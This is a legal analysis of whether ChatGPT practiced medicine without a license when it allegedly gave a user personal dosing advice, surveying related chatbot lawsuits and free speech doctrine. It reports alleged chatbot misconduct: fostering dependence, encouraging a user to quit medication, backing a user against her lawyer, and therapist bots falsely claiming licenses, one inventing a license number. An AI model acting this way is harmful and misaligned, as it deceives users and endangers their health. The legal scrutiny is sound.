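Winters's hospital records could help both sides. One of his doctors rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis, and his occupational therapists wrote of "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". These notes are valuable to Winters because medical staff wrote them about a year before he sued. But the doctor also described the condition as "self-diagnosed from the internet", which OpenAI can quote to argue that Winters diagnosed himself.

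Rosenthal spent weeks in hospital, and hospitals normally ask new patients which drugs they take and which they have stopped, so there should be similar notes about him. A psychiatrist's note from 2025 that Rosenthal had quit his mood stabilizer after consulting ChatGPT would be strong evidence for his case, but a note that he had quit before discussing it with ChatGPT would badly damage it.

Lines's suit resembles Rosenthal's in a different way, since both men allege that they became dependent on ChatGPT and were hospitalized during a mental health crisis. Rosenthal's licensing claim is stronger because the advice he complains about came before the hospital stay. But OpenAI's experts could also argue, as Lines's case suggests, that months of intense conversation can worsen a person's mental illness even without bad advice about drugs. If so, some of Rosenthal's harm may have had nothing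 to do with the mood stabilizer, and the licensing law probably wouldn't cover that part.

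## How have courts treated such claims against chatbot makers?

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's maker practiced medicine without a license. In the closest ruling, from 2007, a federal appeals court held that a company had practiced law without a license in California by selling software that gave customers personalized bankruptcy advice. Judges have let broader lawsuits against chatbot makers continue, but those rulings addressed product liability, free speech and procedure.

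### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" began in November 2025, when the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits asked for one judge to handle their suits and an eighth, all filed in different California courts. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed on February 3, 2026, in *Order Re* (2026). Other plaintiffs had since given notice of four more suits, so he coordinated twelve: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. He left out another suit because he had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice.

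OpenAI supported the petition. Two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose family brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Early plaintiffs often have a reason to object, since joining a large group can mean waiting for everyone else.

The petitioners argued that the eight suits involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. They also warned that separate judges might rule inconsistently, because appellate courts had decided so little about injuries from chatbots. Coordination lets one judge resolve shared legal questions and supervise the exchange of evidence, but the suits remain separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove how ChatGPT harmed him or her.

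The petition was mostly about emotional dependence, delusions and suicide, and had little to do with medical advice. Its lawyers wanted to call the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Five of the eight suits were over deaths, and four used negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog. The petition cites California's laws against involuntary manslaughter and encouraging suicide, but not section 2052.

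A ruling on those negligence claims could still affect Rosenthal's case. OpenAI may argue that a company can't violate a criminal law through software when none of its employees committed the crime. If the judge accepts that argument about the law against encouraging suicide, Rosenthal will have trouble using section 2052 in the same way. Even if the judge rejects it, Rosenthal will have to show that ChatGPT's advice was medical practice.

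Raine's August 2025 complaint, which is part of the coordinated proceeding, alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license. Scott Winters's suit added the claim that it practiced medicine without a license, and ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has placed his case in the same proceeding. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the coordinated cases, could therefore be the first judge to decide whether section 2052 applies to ChatGPT.

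#### Is Rosenthal's suit included?

It is unclear whether Rosenthal will join the other suits against OpenAI. A new suit doesn't join automatically because it names OpenAI. Someone has to ask for it to be added, and other parties can object.

Joining the proceeding has become fairly routine, though. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits on October 16 and expected them to join. One was over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and by December 1 The San Francisco Focal was counting his case among the 33.

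California judges consider whether the suits share important questions, how far each has progressed, whether one judge would be more convenient, and whether separate judges might contradict each other. Rosenthal's claims about engagement and dependence overlap heavily with the existing cases. His claims about drugs and doses overlap less, but Winters was included despite similar claims. The main uncertainty is which model Rosenthal used, because Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the proceeding as about GPT-4o. If most of the relevant chats were with GPT-5, OpenAI or Rosenthal could argue that his case needs different evidence.

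Joining the other suits would probably slow Rosenthal down. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift expected the litigation to last years. But Rosenthal could use documents and testimony that other plaintiffs had already obtained from OpenAI, which would save him a lot of money.

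#### Has the judge ruled on a demurrer?

Press accounts report no court ruling on such a claim as of December 1, 2026. That day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

The delay is weak evidence about the strength of the claims, because Murphy's February order paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a permanent judge, and it barred further challenges to the complaints during the pause.

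The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI calls it a service in its filings, according to The San Francisco Focal, and if the judge agrees, the company won't face strict product liability. The families answer that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

Judges have disagreed about this in lawsuits over social media and children's mental health. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, overseeing a similar coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles, dismissed the product liability claims against the platforms but let a negligence claim continue. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in a federal court in Oakland, examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed product claims over some features. Schulman doesn't have to follow either judge, but if he takes Kuhl's approach, Rosenthal could lose his design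 claim and keep his ordinary negligence claim, which is probably his best.

Calling ChatGPT a service will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that Rosenthal was only using a tool to treat himself. OpenAI can say without contradiction that ChatGPT is an information service and not a medical one, but the dispute will then depend on what ChatGPT wrote to him.

Whatever Schulman decides won't bind other trial judges, even in California. Only a published appellate decision would, and that could take a long time. If he rejects a demurrer, OpenAI normally can't appeal until the case ends, although it can ask the Court of Appeal to review the ruling before then.

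#### A federal case that won't wait

A federal judge could decide some of the same questions first. *Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns the same murder-suicide as First County Bank's case. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because of the similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

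Federal courts may pause a suit because of a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg concluded there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling was about which court should hear the case and when. It did not involve the licensing law, and OpenAI's failure to stop the suit is not evidence that the plaintiffs' account is true.

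### What did the court decide in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*?

The best-known ruling against a chatbot maker comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, which had invested heavily in the company. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users.

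In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia proceed with claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The companies had filed a motion to dismiss, the federal equivalent of a demurrer, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

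#### Product or ideas?

Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as a missing age check. She did not extend product liability to the ideas or expressions that users encountered in it, such as a cruel sentence from a character.

This gives Rosenthal another reason to challenge ChatGPT's features rather than a false statement about a drug. The argument that ChatGPT should have refused to write a dosing schedule falls between the two, because a refusal is a feature of the software but the schedule is text.

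Conway applied Florida law, and a California judge doesn't have to follow her. Her reasoning is still useful because Schulman faces nearly the same question.

#### Were the chatbot's words speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. It compared Garcia's case to a 1980s lawsuit in which parents blamed their son's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". Courts rejected such claims because the song was protected speech.

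Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She described the output as "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and thought the company had not explained why those words should count as speech.

Conway declined to accept the First Amendment defense on a motion to dismiss, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence. ArentFox Schiff's statement that the ruling "rejected" the defense is therefore too strong. Conway had no reason to consider how free speech law applies to professional licensing, because Garcia had not asked her to enforce a licensing law.

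#### The bot that posed as a therapist

Garcia also alleged that Setzer had talked to characters that presented themselves as therapists, including one that claimed to be licensed. She used this mainly to support her claim under Florida's law against deceptive business practices. That claim also survived the motion to dismiss, but Conway did not decide whether a chatbot, or the company running it, can practice therapy without a license.

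Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families, including Garcia's, in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff. No jury will therefore decide Garcia's case, and the settlement isn't an admission of liability. No appellate court will review Conway's rulings on products and speech either, so other judges can give them as much or as little weight as they like.

Even a verdict for Garcia on the therapist allegation would have helped Rosenthal only a little, because claiming to be a licensed therapist is a form of holding out, while Rosenthal's theory depends on what ChatGPT advised him to do.

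#### Google and the founders

Conway also refused to dismiss Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, from the case. She found that her court had jurisdiction over them because they were personally involved in the product, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia. She also found that Garcia had alleged enough to support a claim that Google knowingly gave Character.AI significant help.

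The part about Google is somewhat relevant to section 2052, which also punishes people who aid an unlicensed practitioner. A cloud company or investor that knowingly helped ChatGPT give unlawful medical advice might face a similar argument. But Conway considered help with a harmful product, and under section 2052 a court would first have to find that somebody had practiced medicine.

### When has OpenAI won?

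Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and it falsely said Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The ABA Journal attributes the result partly to OpenAI's warnings that its output is sometimes incorrect. It also mattered that the journalist had good reasons to doubt the summary and soon worked out that it was false, so the summary did Walters little harm. Walters also produced no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, while OpenAI described its efforts to reduce errors.

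The Walters ruling is more useful to OpenAI than its subject suggests, because the judge considered evidence about whether the company had been careless. Walters had no expert who could name a specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken and explain why it would have worked, and Rosenthal's lawyers will need one.

The warnings should help OpenAI less against Rosenthal. The journalist did not rely on ChatGPT's mistake, whereas Rosenthal alleges that he followed its advice and ended up in hospital.

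### What have governments and consumer groups done?

#### Complaints about "therapist" bots

In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and state licensing boards to investigate "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The groups accused the companies of enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine and the impersonation of mental health professionals.

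The groups had also made a chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it that it was not licensed. When they asked, it claimed to have a license anyway. A single test can't show how often this happens, but the result is a problem for any company that relies on its instructions to a model as proof that it stayed out of medicine.

These complaints requested an investigation and were not lawsuits, so no judge had to rule on them. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI that August over the marketing of chatbots as mental health tools. The next month, the FTC demanded information from seven companies about how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC's inquiry is broader than licensing, and neither step is a finding that anyone broke the law.

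#### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licenses, sued Character.AI under the state's Medical Practice Act. According to ArentFox Schiff, the department alleges that chatbots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a physician assistant's license number. Commentators described the suit as the first state enforcement action of its kind.

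ArentFox Schiff reports no ruling in the case. The case matters because a state regulator is applying a medical licensing law to a chatbot company, and a judge may have to decide whether the law applies. The company will probably argue that a character in an entertainment app is obviously fictional. It might also say that a user, not the company, created the character.

OpenAI could not make either argument in Rosenthal's case, where ChatGPT was answering as itself. Pennsylvania's case is easier in other ways. An invented license number is a false statement that anyone can check, while Rosenthal has to show that ChatGPT's advice amounted to treatment. As a regulator, Pennsylvania also does not need to prove that the chatbot put anyone in hospital.

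If Pennsylvania wins only because the bots claimed to be licensed, the ruling will do little to help Rosenthal. A ruling that the company itself practiced medicine through its software would help much more, though it would still be an interpretation of another state's law.

#### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

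That makes them poor evidence for Rosenthal's theory. They show that states are willing to sue OpenAI, but a state can accuse a company of misleading parents or endangering children without claiming that it practiced medicine. California's attorney general is not among the eight.

### When has software practiced law?

Courts have more experience with software that gives legal advice. States ban the unlicensed practice of law for much the same reason they ban unlicensed medicine: customers have trouble judging an adviser's competence until it is too late.

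#### The bankruptcy program

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a website that helped people file for bankruptcy. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use it and entered his income, debts and property. The software filled in his court forms, selected which legal exemptions to claim and added the relevant citations. Exemptions let a bankrupt person keep certain property. The bankruptcy trustee noticed mistakes in the forms and asked Reynoso who had prepared them.

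The company, Frankfort Digital Services, argued that it had only licensed software and that Reynoso had prepared his own forms. The judges held instead that the company had prepared the documents through its program and had practiced law without a license under California's standards. They said it had given Reynoso "personalized—albeit automated—counsel".

This case is the best precedent for Rosenthal on who was practicing. Reynoso operated the program himself, and no employee read his answers or chose his exemptions, but the court still held the company responsible for the advice. The judges did not need to treat the program as a person or find that it understood bankruptcy law.

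The case has limits as a precedent. The company had advertised its program as an expert system that knew the law, and it offered customers information about loopholes. The judges relied on both those claims and the personalized advice, and they expressly declined to decide whether software alone could practice law. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional care, so it can argue that it never created the same impression.

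The bankruptcy program also differed from ChatGPT because its programmers had written rules for choosing exemptions, so people at the company had in effect decided on the advice beforehand. OpenAI's employees trained a model that produces answers nobody wrote in advance. That difference might matter if section 2052 requires some kind of intent, but it matters less if the question is whose service gave the advice.

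Because the Ninth Circuit is a federal court, California's state courts may find its reading of state law persuasive but are free to reject it.

#### Disclaimers and human help

A Texas case shows how else a court or legislature might respond. In 1999 a federal judge there ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program for making wills and contracts, was practicing law without a license. Within months the state legislature exempted software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court threw out the ruling.

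OpenAI uses almost the same phrase about doctors. But the Texas disclaimer works because lawmakers wrote it into a statute, and section 2052 contains no similar exemption for software. The California legislature could add one if it thought the benefits of medical chatbots outweighed the danger.

In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri sued a website that prepared legal documents from their answers to a questionnaire. A federal judge thought a jury could find that LegalZoom had practiced law, and distinguished its service from a book of blank forms. The company then settled.

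Part of that ruling helps OpenAI. The judge emphasized that LegalZoom's employees reviewed and worked on customers' documents, and nobody has reported that a person at OpenAI reviewed Rosenthal's chats. But it would be strange to allow medical advice because no person checked it, when the law would forbid the same advice if someone had.

#### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay advertised itself as the world's first robot lawyer. MillerKing, a small Chicago law firm, sued it for practicing law without a license and for false advertising. In November 2023, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* because the firm had not shown the concrete injury required for standing to sue in federal court. The firm did not allege that it had lost a client or any income because of DoNotPay.

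The judge therefore never decided whether DoNotPay practiced law. Rosenthal, by contrast, used the chatbot himself and alleges that its advice put him in hospital, so standing is likely to be a problem only for his claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

The FTC had more success against DoNotPay by challenging its advertising. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025. Regulators may prefer this approach because it is usually easier to determine whether an AI company's claims were true than to decide what counts as practicing a profession.

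#### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. A woman had settled a disability claim with the insurer. She later came to doubt her lawyer's advice and gave ChatGPT an email from him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged her doubts. She dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write many court filings to try to reopen the settled case.

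Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI practiced law without a license, interfered with the settlement and misused the court process. It wants $10 million in punitive damages and compensation for its legal costs.

The alleged facts resemble Rosenthal's more than those of any other legal case. Both users had a licensed professional, and ChatGPT allegedly supported a decision to reject that professional's plan. A ruling that OpenAI practiced law would be the most direct support yet for the idea that the company, not its software or its user, gives the advice.

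Nippon Life never asked ChatGPT for advice. It is suing over the cost of defending itself against someone who did, so a judge could dismiss its claim because licensing laws protect clients and not their opponents. A dismissal on that ground would not hurt Rosenthal's case, because Rosenthal belongs to the group that section 2052 is meant to protect.

### What carries over from law to medicine?

The idea that automated advice can be professional advice carries over well from law to medicine. So does the rule in *Reynoso* that a company can be responsible for advice a program generates from facts the customer types in. People may represent themselves in court and treat themselves at home, so judges in both fields have to distinguish self-help tools from advisers.

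Unlicensed practice is in one respect easier to argue in medicine than in law. California's ban on unlicensed legal practice doesn't list what counts as practicing law, and judges have had to work it out over many years. The medical ban, Section 2052, lists diagnosing, treating and prescribing, so Rosenthal can argue that a personal dosing instruction is a prescription without first persuading a court to adopt a general definition of practicing medicine.

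The written work is less comparable. A bankruptcy petition is a finished document filed with a court, and anyone can see which exemptions the software selected. Medical advice often comes in pieces during a long conversation, mixed with sympathy and general facts. The comparison with *Reynoso* is fairly close if ChatGPT wrote Rosenthal a schedule, but none of the legal software cases helps him much if it only told him that he was brave to trust himself.

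Those cases also do not help with causation. Rosenthal has to prove that ChatGPT's advice led to his hospital stay, whereas the trustee in *Reynoso* did not have to prove that the software had injured anyone. The remedy in *Reynoso* was mainly fines and the return of fees.

| Case | Theory | Court | Outcome | What it decides for Rosenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Mainly defective design and negligence; Winters adds unlicensed medicine | San Francisco Superior Court | Pending, with 33 suits and no reported demurrer ruling as of December 1, 2026 | Nothing yet, but it may produce the first ruling on section 2052 and ChatGPT |
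| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Wrongful death | Federal court, San Francisco | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit in April 2026 | Nothing about licensing |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability, wrongful death and deceptive practices | Federal court, Florida | Most claims survived in May 2025; reported settlement in January 2026 | Some support for a design claim, none for the licensing theory |
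| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation | State court, Georgia | OpenAI won in May 2025 | He will need evidence of a precaution that OpenAI should have taken |
| Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI | Bots posed as licensed medical professionals | Pennsylvania | Filed in May 2026; no reported ruling | Nothing yet, and it concerns holding out more than treatment |
| Consumer groups' complaints | Unlicensed practice by "therapist" bots | None; sent to regulators in June 2025 | No court ruling | Nothing |
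| *In re Reynoso* | Unlicensed practice of law by software | U.S. Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit | Company lost in 2007 | A company can be responsible for automated, personalized advice, but the ruling doesn't bind California courts |
| *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* | Unlicensed practice of law and false advertising | Federal court, Illinois | Dismissed in November 2023 for lack of standing | Nothing about licensing; he alleges the kind of injury that the law firm lacked |
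| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | Unlicensed practice of law and interference with a settlement | Federal court, Illinois | Filed in March 2026 | The complaint decides nothing, but a ruling could show whether OpenAI itself gives ChatGPT's advice |

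## Do free speech law or Section 230 protect the advice?

Free speech law gives OpenAI a serious defense against the licensing theory. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, probably doesn't protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT wrote the advice itself. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a counselor's words to a client are speech even if a state calls them treatment, and Rosenthal's complaint is also about words. But that case didn't involve an unlicensed adviser on prescription drugs, and the Court's reasoning is a bigger obstacle to a claim based on section 2052 than to an ordinary negligence claim.

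### Why is there a constitutional problem?

If a court enforced California's section 2052 against OpenAI, it would be penalizing words rather than a physical act such as unlicensed surgery. The judges in *Bowland* anticipated this difficulty, remarking that the law might need more precise wording if free speech were at stake.

The First Amendment applies to Rosenthal's private lawsuit, even though it restricts governments, because a court that awards him damages is enforcing state law. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court denied damages to a Marine's father because the First Amendment protected the people who had picketed his son's funeral.

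Much of the fight over licensing laws is about which test judges should use, because they examine some restrictions on speech more strictly than others. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest. Rational-basis review, the most lenient test, requires only a sensible connection to a legitimate goal, and the government usually wins.

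### The argument for protection

OpenAI could argue as follows:

1. ChatGPT's replies are speech, or at least Rosenthal had a right to receive them.
2. Section 2052 restricts those replies because of their content. ChatGPT may explain the history of lithium to him, but not how much of it he should take.
3. California can't avoid the problem by calling the advice "treatment".
4. The restriction must therefore pass strict scrutiny.

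It is unsettled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold at an early stage that it was. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even if the output is speech, the Constitution doesn't automatically protect it.

OpenAI has better support for the third step. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), crisis pregnancy clinics, which generally oppose abortion, challenged a California law that required licensed clinics to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. California defended the law as a regulation of "professional speech". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the clinics and found no persuasive reason to treat such speech as a category with less protection.

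The court recognized two exceptions. States may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and they may regulate professional conduct even if doing so incidentally affects speech. Rosenthal would want to rely on the second exception, but the court has since narrowed it.

#### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who counsels clients only through conversation. A 2019 state law allowed counselors to help young clients accept being gay or transgender, but not to try to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Counselors who broke the law risked a fine or the loss of their license. Two lower courts decided that Colorado was regulating professional conduct, so they applied rational-basis review and refused to block the law.

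In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Chiles's speech did not become conduct just because Colorado could describe it as a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". It also didn't matter that in other situations the law mostly covered conduct, such as the use of electric shocks. The court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

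Gorsuch also explained when a restriction on speech is incidental. A state may restrict speech closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag.

Section 2052 fits neither description well when the only evidence is a chat log. Rosenthal broke no law by quitting his own medication, just as Chiles's clients were free to try to change their behavior. California objects to an unlicensed dosing schedule because of its content. The exception might still cover advice to take a prescription-only drug without a prescription, because possessing the drug that way is generally illegal.

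*Chiles* is therefore a problem for the licensing theory. Even if Rosenthal persuaded a court that ChatGPT was "treating" him under section 2052, OpenAI could reply that First Amendment protection does not depend on whether a statute calls speech treatment.

### The argument against protection

Rosenthal's best reply is that Colorado told a qualified counselor which views she could express, while California's Section 2052 requires people to show that they are qualified before they treat patients. Gorsuch drew this distinction too, writing that licensing laws have traditionally addressed the qualifications a person must have. He didn't hold that every such law is valid, but he didn't need to question them to decide the case.

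California's law is also more neutral than the one in *Chiles*. It bars ChatGPT from prescribing without a license, whether the prescription is for a double dose or a taper. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result in *Chiles* but wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that courts might not need to apply the strictest test to such laws when they regulate speech in doctors' and counselors' offices. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, would have left states even more room to regulate medical care. So at least three justices seem open to a weaker test for a law like section 2052.

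California's exemption for alternative practitioners does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug, but it lets practitioners recommend staying on one. OpenAI could argue that this discriminates between two views of the same drug. Rosenthal's lawyers can mostly avoid this argument by relying on section 2052 itself.

History may also help Rosenthal. Colorado argued that its law belonged to a long tradition of medical licensing, but Gorsuch noted that the first licensing bill for counselors apparently dated only from 1976. States have licensed doctors for much longer, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia licensing law in 1889. California's 1926 definition of prescribing already covered something a person can do with words alone.

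OpenAI could answer that old licensing cases usually involved healers who also touched their patients or sold them remedies. The majority in *Chiles* wanted specific historical evidence and refused to recognize a general exception for "substandard care". So Rosenthal's lawyers would need to find early cases in which states punished advice alone.

In describing Chiles's practice, the majority also noted that she did not prescribe medication, but it did not hold that prescribing is unprotected. Still, the justices probably did not think their ruling made it legal for anyone to give dosing advice online.

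### Emails about pets and advice about diets

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on laws closer to section 2052, with opposite results.

Ronald Hines, a retired veterinarian with a Texas license, answered questions about pets by email, often for free. Texas required veterinarians to examine an animal in person before treating it, though it already allowed doctors to treat people remotely. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit noted that Hines performed no surgery and prescribed no medication, and Judge Don Willett wrote that he "merely sends emails".

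The court held that Texas was restricting speech and had failed to show the harms it feared were real, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Telehealth Veterinarian Wins Speech Suit Over Emailed Care* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal on April 20, 2026, three weeks after *Chiles*, according to the Institute for Justice's *Texas Veterinary Speech II*, a page by Hines's lawyers. Declining an appeal doesn't mean the justices approved of the ruling.

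*Hines* helps OpenAI because the court treated the advice as speech even though it was about individual animals. But Hines had a license, and Texas was regulating how he did his job. He was not claiming a right to give veterinary advice without qualifications. Rosenthal's complaint is also not about the lack of an in-person exam, which California doesn't always require even of doctors.

Heather Del Castillo's position was more like OpenAI's. She ran a health-coaching business in Florida without a dietitian's license and gave her clients "tailored advice" on food and exercise, according to Law Street Media's *11th Circuit Sides with Fla. Department of Health in Licensing Challenge*. She called herself a holistic health coach, not a dietitian. After a licensed dietitian complained, the state accused her of breaking its law on dietetics and nutrition.

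Del Castillo argued that the law violated her right to free speech, but the Eleventh Circuit ruled against her in *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022). The judges held that Florida was regulating professional conduct and "only incidentally burdened Del Castillo's speech", as WUSF's *A federal court says requiring a license to give dietary advice* (2022) quotes them. Bloomberg Law's *Health Coach Loses Free-Speech Case Over Florida Licensing Law* (2022) reports that they considered themselves bound by an earlier decision of their own court and rejected her argument that *NIFLA* had overturned it.

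Del Castillo's loss is the most useful result for Rosenthal, because she gave personal health advice without a license. The reasoning behind it is less secure than it was in 2022, because the majority in *Chiles* rejected the idea that a state can regulate pure speech under a law that mostly covers conduct. A court could still reach the same result by reasoning that Florida only required Del Castillo to prove her competence, which would fit what Gorsuch wrote about qualifications.

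#### Which decisions bind a California court?

Only *NIFLA* and *Chiles* bind a judge in San Francisco, because state courts must follow the U.S. Supreme Court on the First Amendment but not the lower federal courts. The judge may draw on *Hines* or *Del Castillo* or ignore both.

That includes the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its decision in *Tingley v. Ferguson* (2022) upheld a Washington State ban on conversion therapy, and its reasoning about talk as professional conduct would have helped Rosenthal. His lawyers can no longer rely on that reasoning because the U.S. Supreme Court abrogated the decision in *Chiles*.

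### Could section 2052 pass the strictest test?

If a court applied strict scrutiny, Rosenthal could easily show a compelling interest in protecting patients from incompetent treatment. The parties would argue over whether the restriction is narrowly tailored to that interest. OpenAI could propose a less restrictive rule that lets a chatbot discuss doses as long as it warns users that it isn't a doctor.

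Rosenthal could answer that lawmakers already let alternative practitioners rely on disclosure, but not when they advise someone to stop a prescribed drug. In OpenAI's favor, section 2052 covers every condition, even a blemish, and can apply even when the advice is correct.

The breadth would matter less if OpenAI challenged only the law's application to ChatGPT and the court's order covered only personal dosing instructions.

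Laws also sometimes survive strict scrutiny. Gorsuch relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the federal government threatened to prosecute people who gave expert advice to terrorist groups. The court treated the advice as speech, examined the law closely, and upheld it.

### Which of Rosenthal's claims are most exposed?

Colorado compared its law to malpractice suits, in which courts have long held professionals liable for careless words. Gorsuch replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that the defendant's breach of duty caused an injury. These requirements leave room for protected speech, whereas Colorado's law let the state punish a counselor without proving that she had hurt anyone.

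That passage favors Rosenthal's ordinary negligence claim, which has the same requirements. It supports the negligence per se claim slightly less, because OpenAI could argue that a presumption of carelessness removes some of that room.

If he has pleaded a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, it is the one most vulnerable to a free speech defense. He would not have to prove carelessness to seek an order controlling what ChatGPT may write in the future, and judges are especially wary of orders that forbid speech in advance. OpenAI would have a strong objection to an order requiring refusals as broad as those Winters wants.

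### Why do publishers of wrong advice usually escape liability?

OpenAI can also make a free speech argument unrelated to licensing. People who follow bad advice in a book can rarely recover damages from its publisher.

The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the case of the two mushroom hunters. The court rejected their product liability claim and held that Putnam had no duty to check the guide's accuracy. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the guide. The court also refused to require a warning that the guide might be incomplete, because Putnam would have had to check the contents to know what to warn about.

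The court feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake. It cited many similar rulings, including two that found publishers not liable when a nursing student treated herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook and when a reader died of complications from a diet.

The comparison between ChatGPT and a reference book is fairly good when ChatGPT makes a general statement about two drugs. That could be a problem for Rosenthal's allegation that ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions, if ChatGPT was stating a general fact rather than advising him to combine the drugs.

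#### Is individualized advice different?

OpenAI's position is probably different from that of Putnam, the publisher in *Winter*, and the opinion contains some of the reasons. Putnam was distributing somebody else's text, while OpenAI runs the system that composed the advice. Putnam also knew nothing about its readers. If Rosenthal's symptoms and medication history were available to ChatGPT, it was in a better position than any publisher to avoid harming him.

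The judges also left open the possibility of liability where someone has taken on "a special undertaking or responsibility". They mentioned a California case in which a shopper could sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over a product the magazine had examined and given its seal of approval. Rosenthal could argue that a company takes on a similar responsibility when its chatbot answers a patient's questions about his own treatment for months.

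Justice Byron White proposed a clearer test in *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 case about investment newsletters. Under his test, someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment about that client's circumstances is practicing a profession, while someone who offers the same advice to the general public is a publisher. A tapering schedule written for one patient therefore looks like professional practice. But White spoke for only three justices, and *NIFLA* makes it risky to rest the whole argument on a special rule for professionals.

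OpenAI could point out that the Ninth Circuit refused to separate guides to dangerous activities from other advice books, because ideas often lead to action. A line between general and personal advice seems easier to draw, since it depends on whether ChatGPT used facts about Rosenthal, not on how risky the subject is. The court was also willing to treat aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass, and a dosing schedule that a patient follows each morning is similar in some ways.

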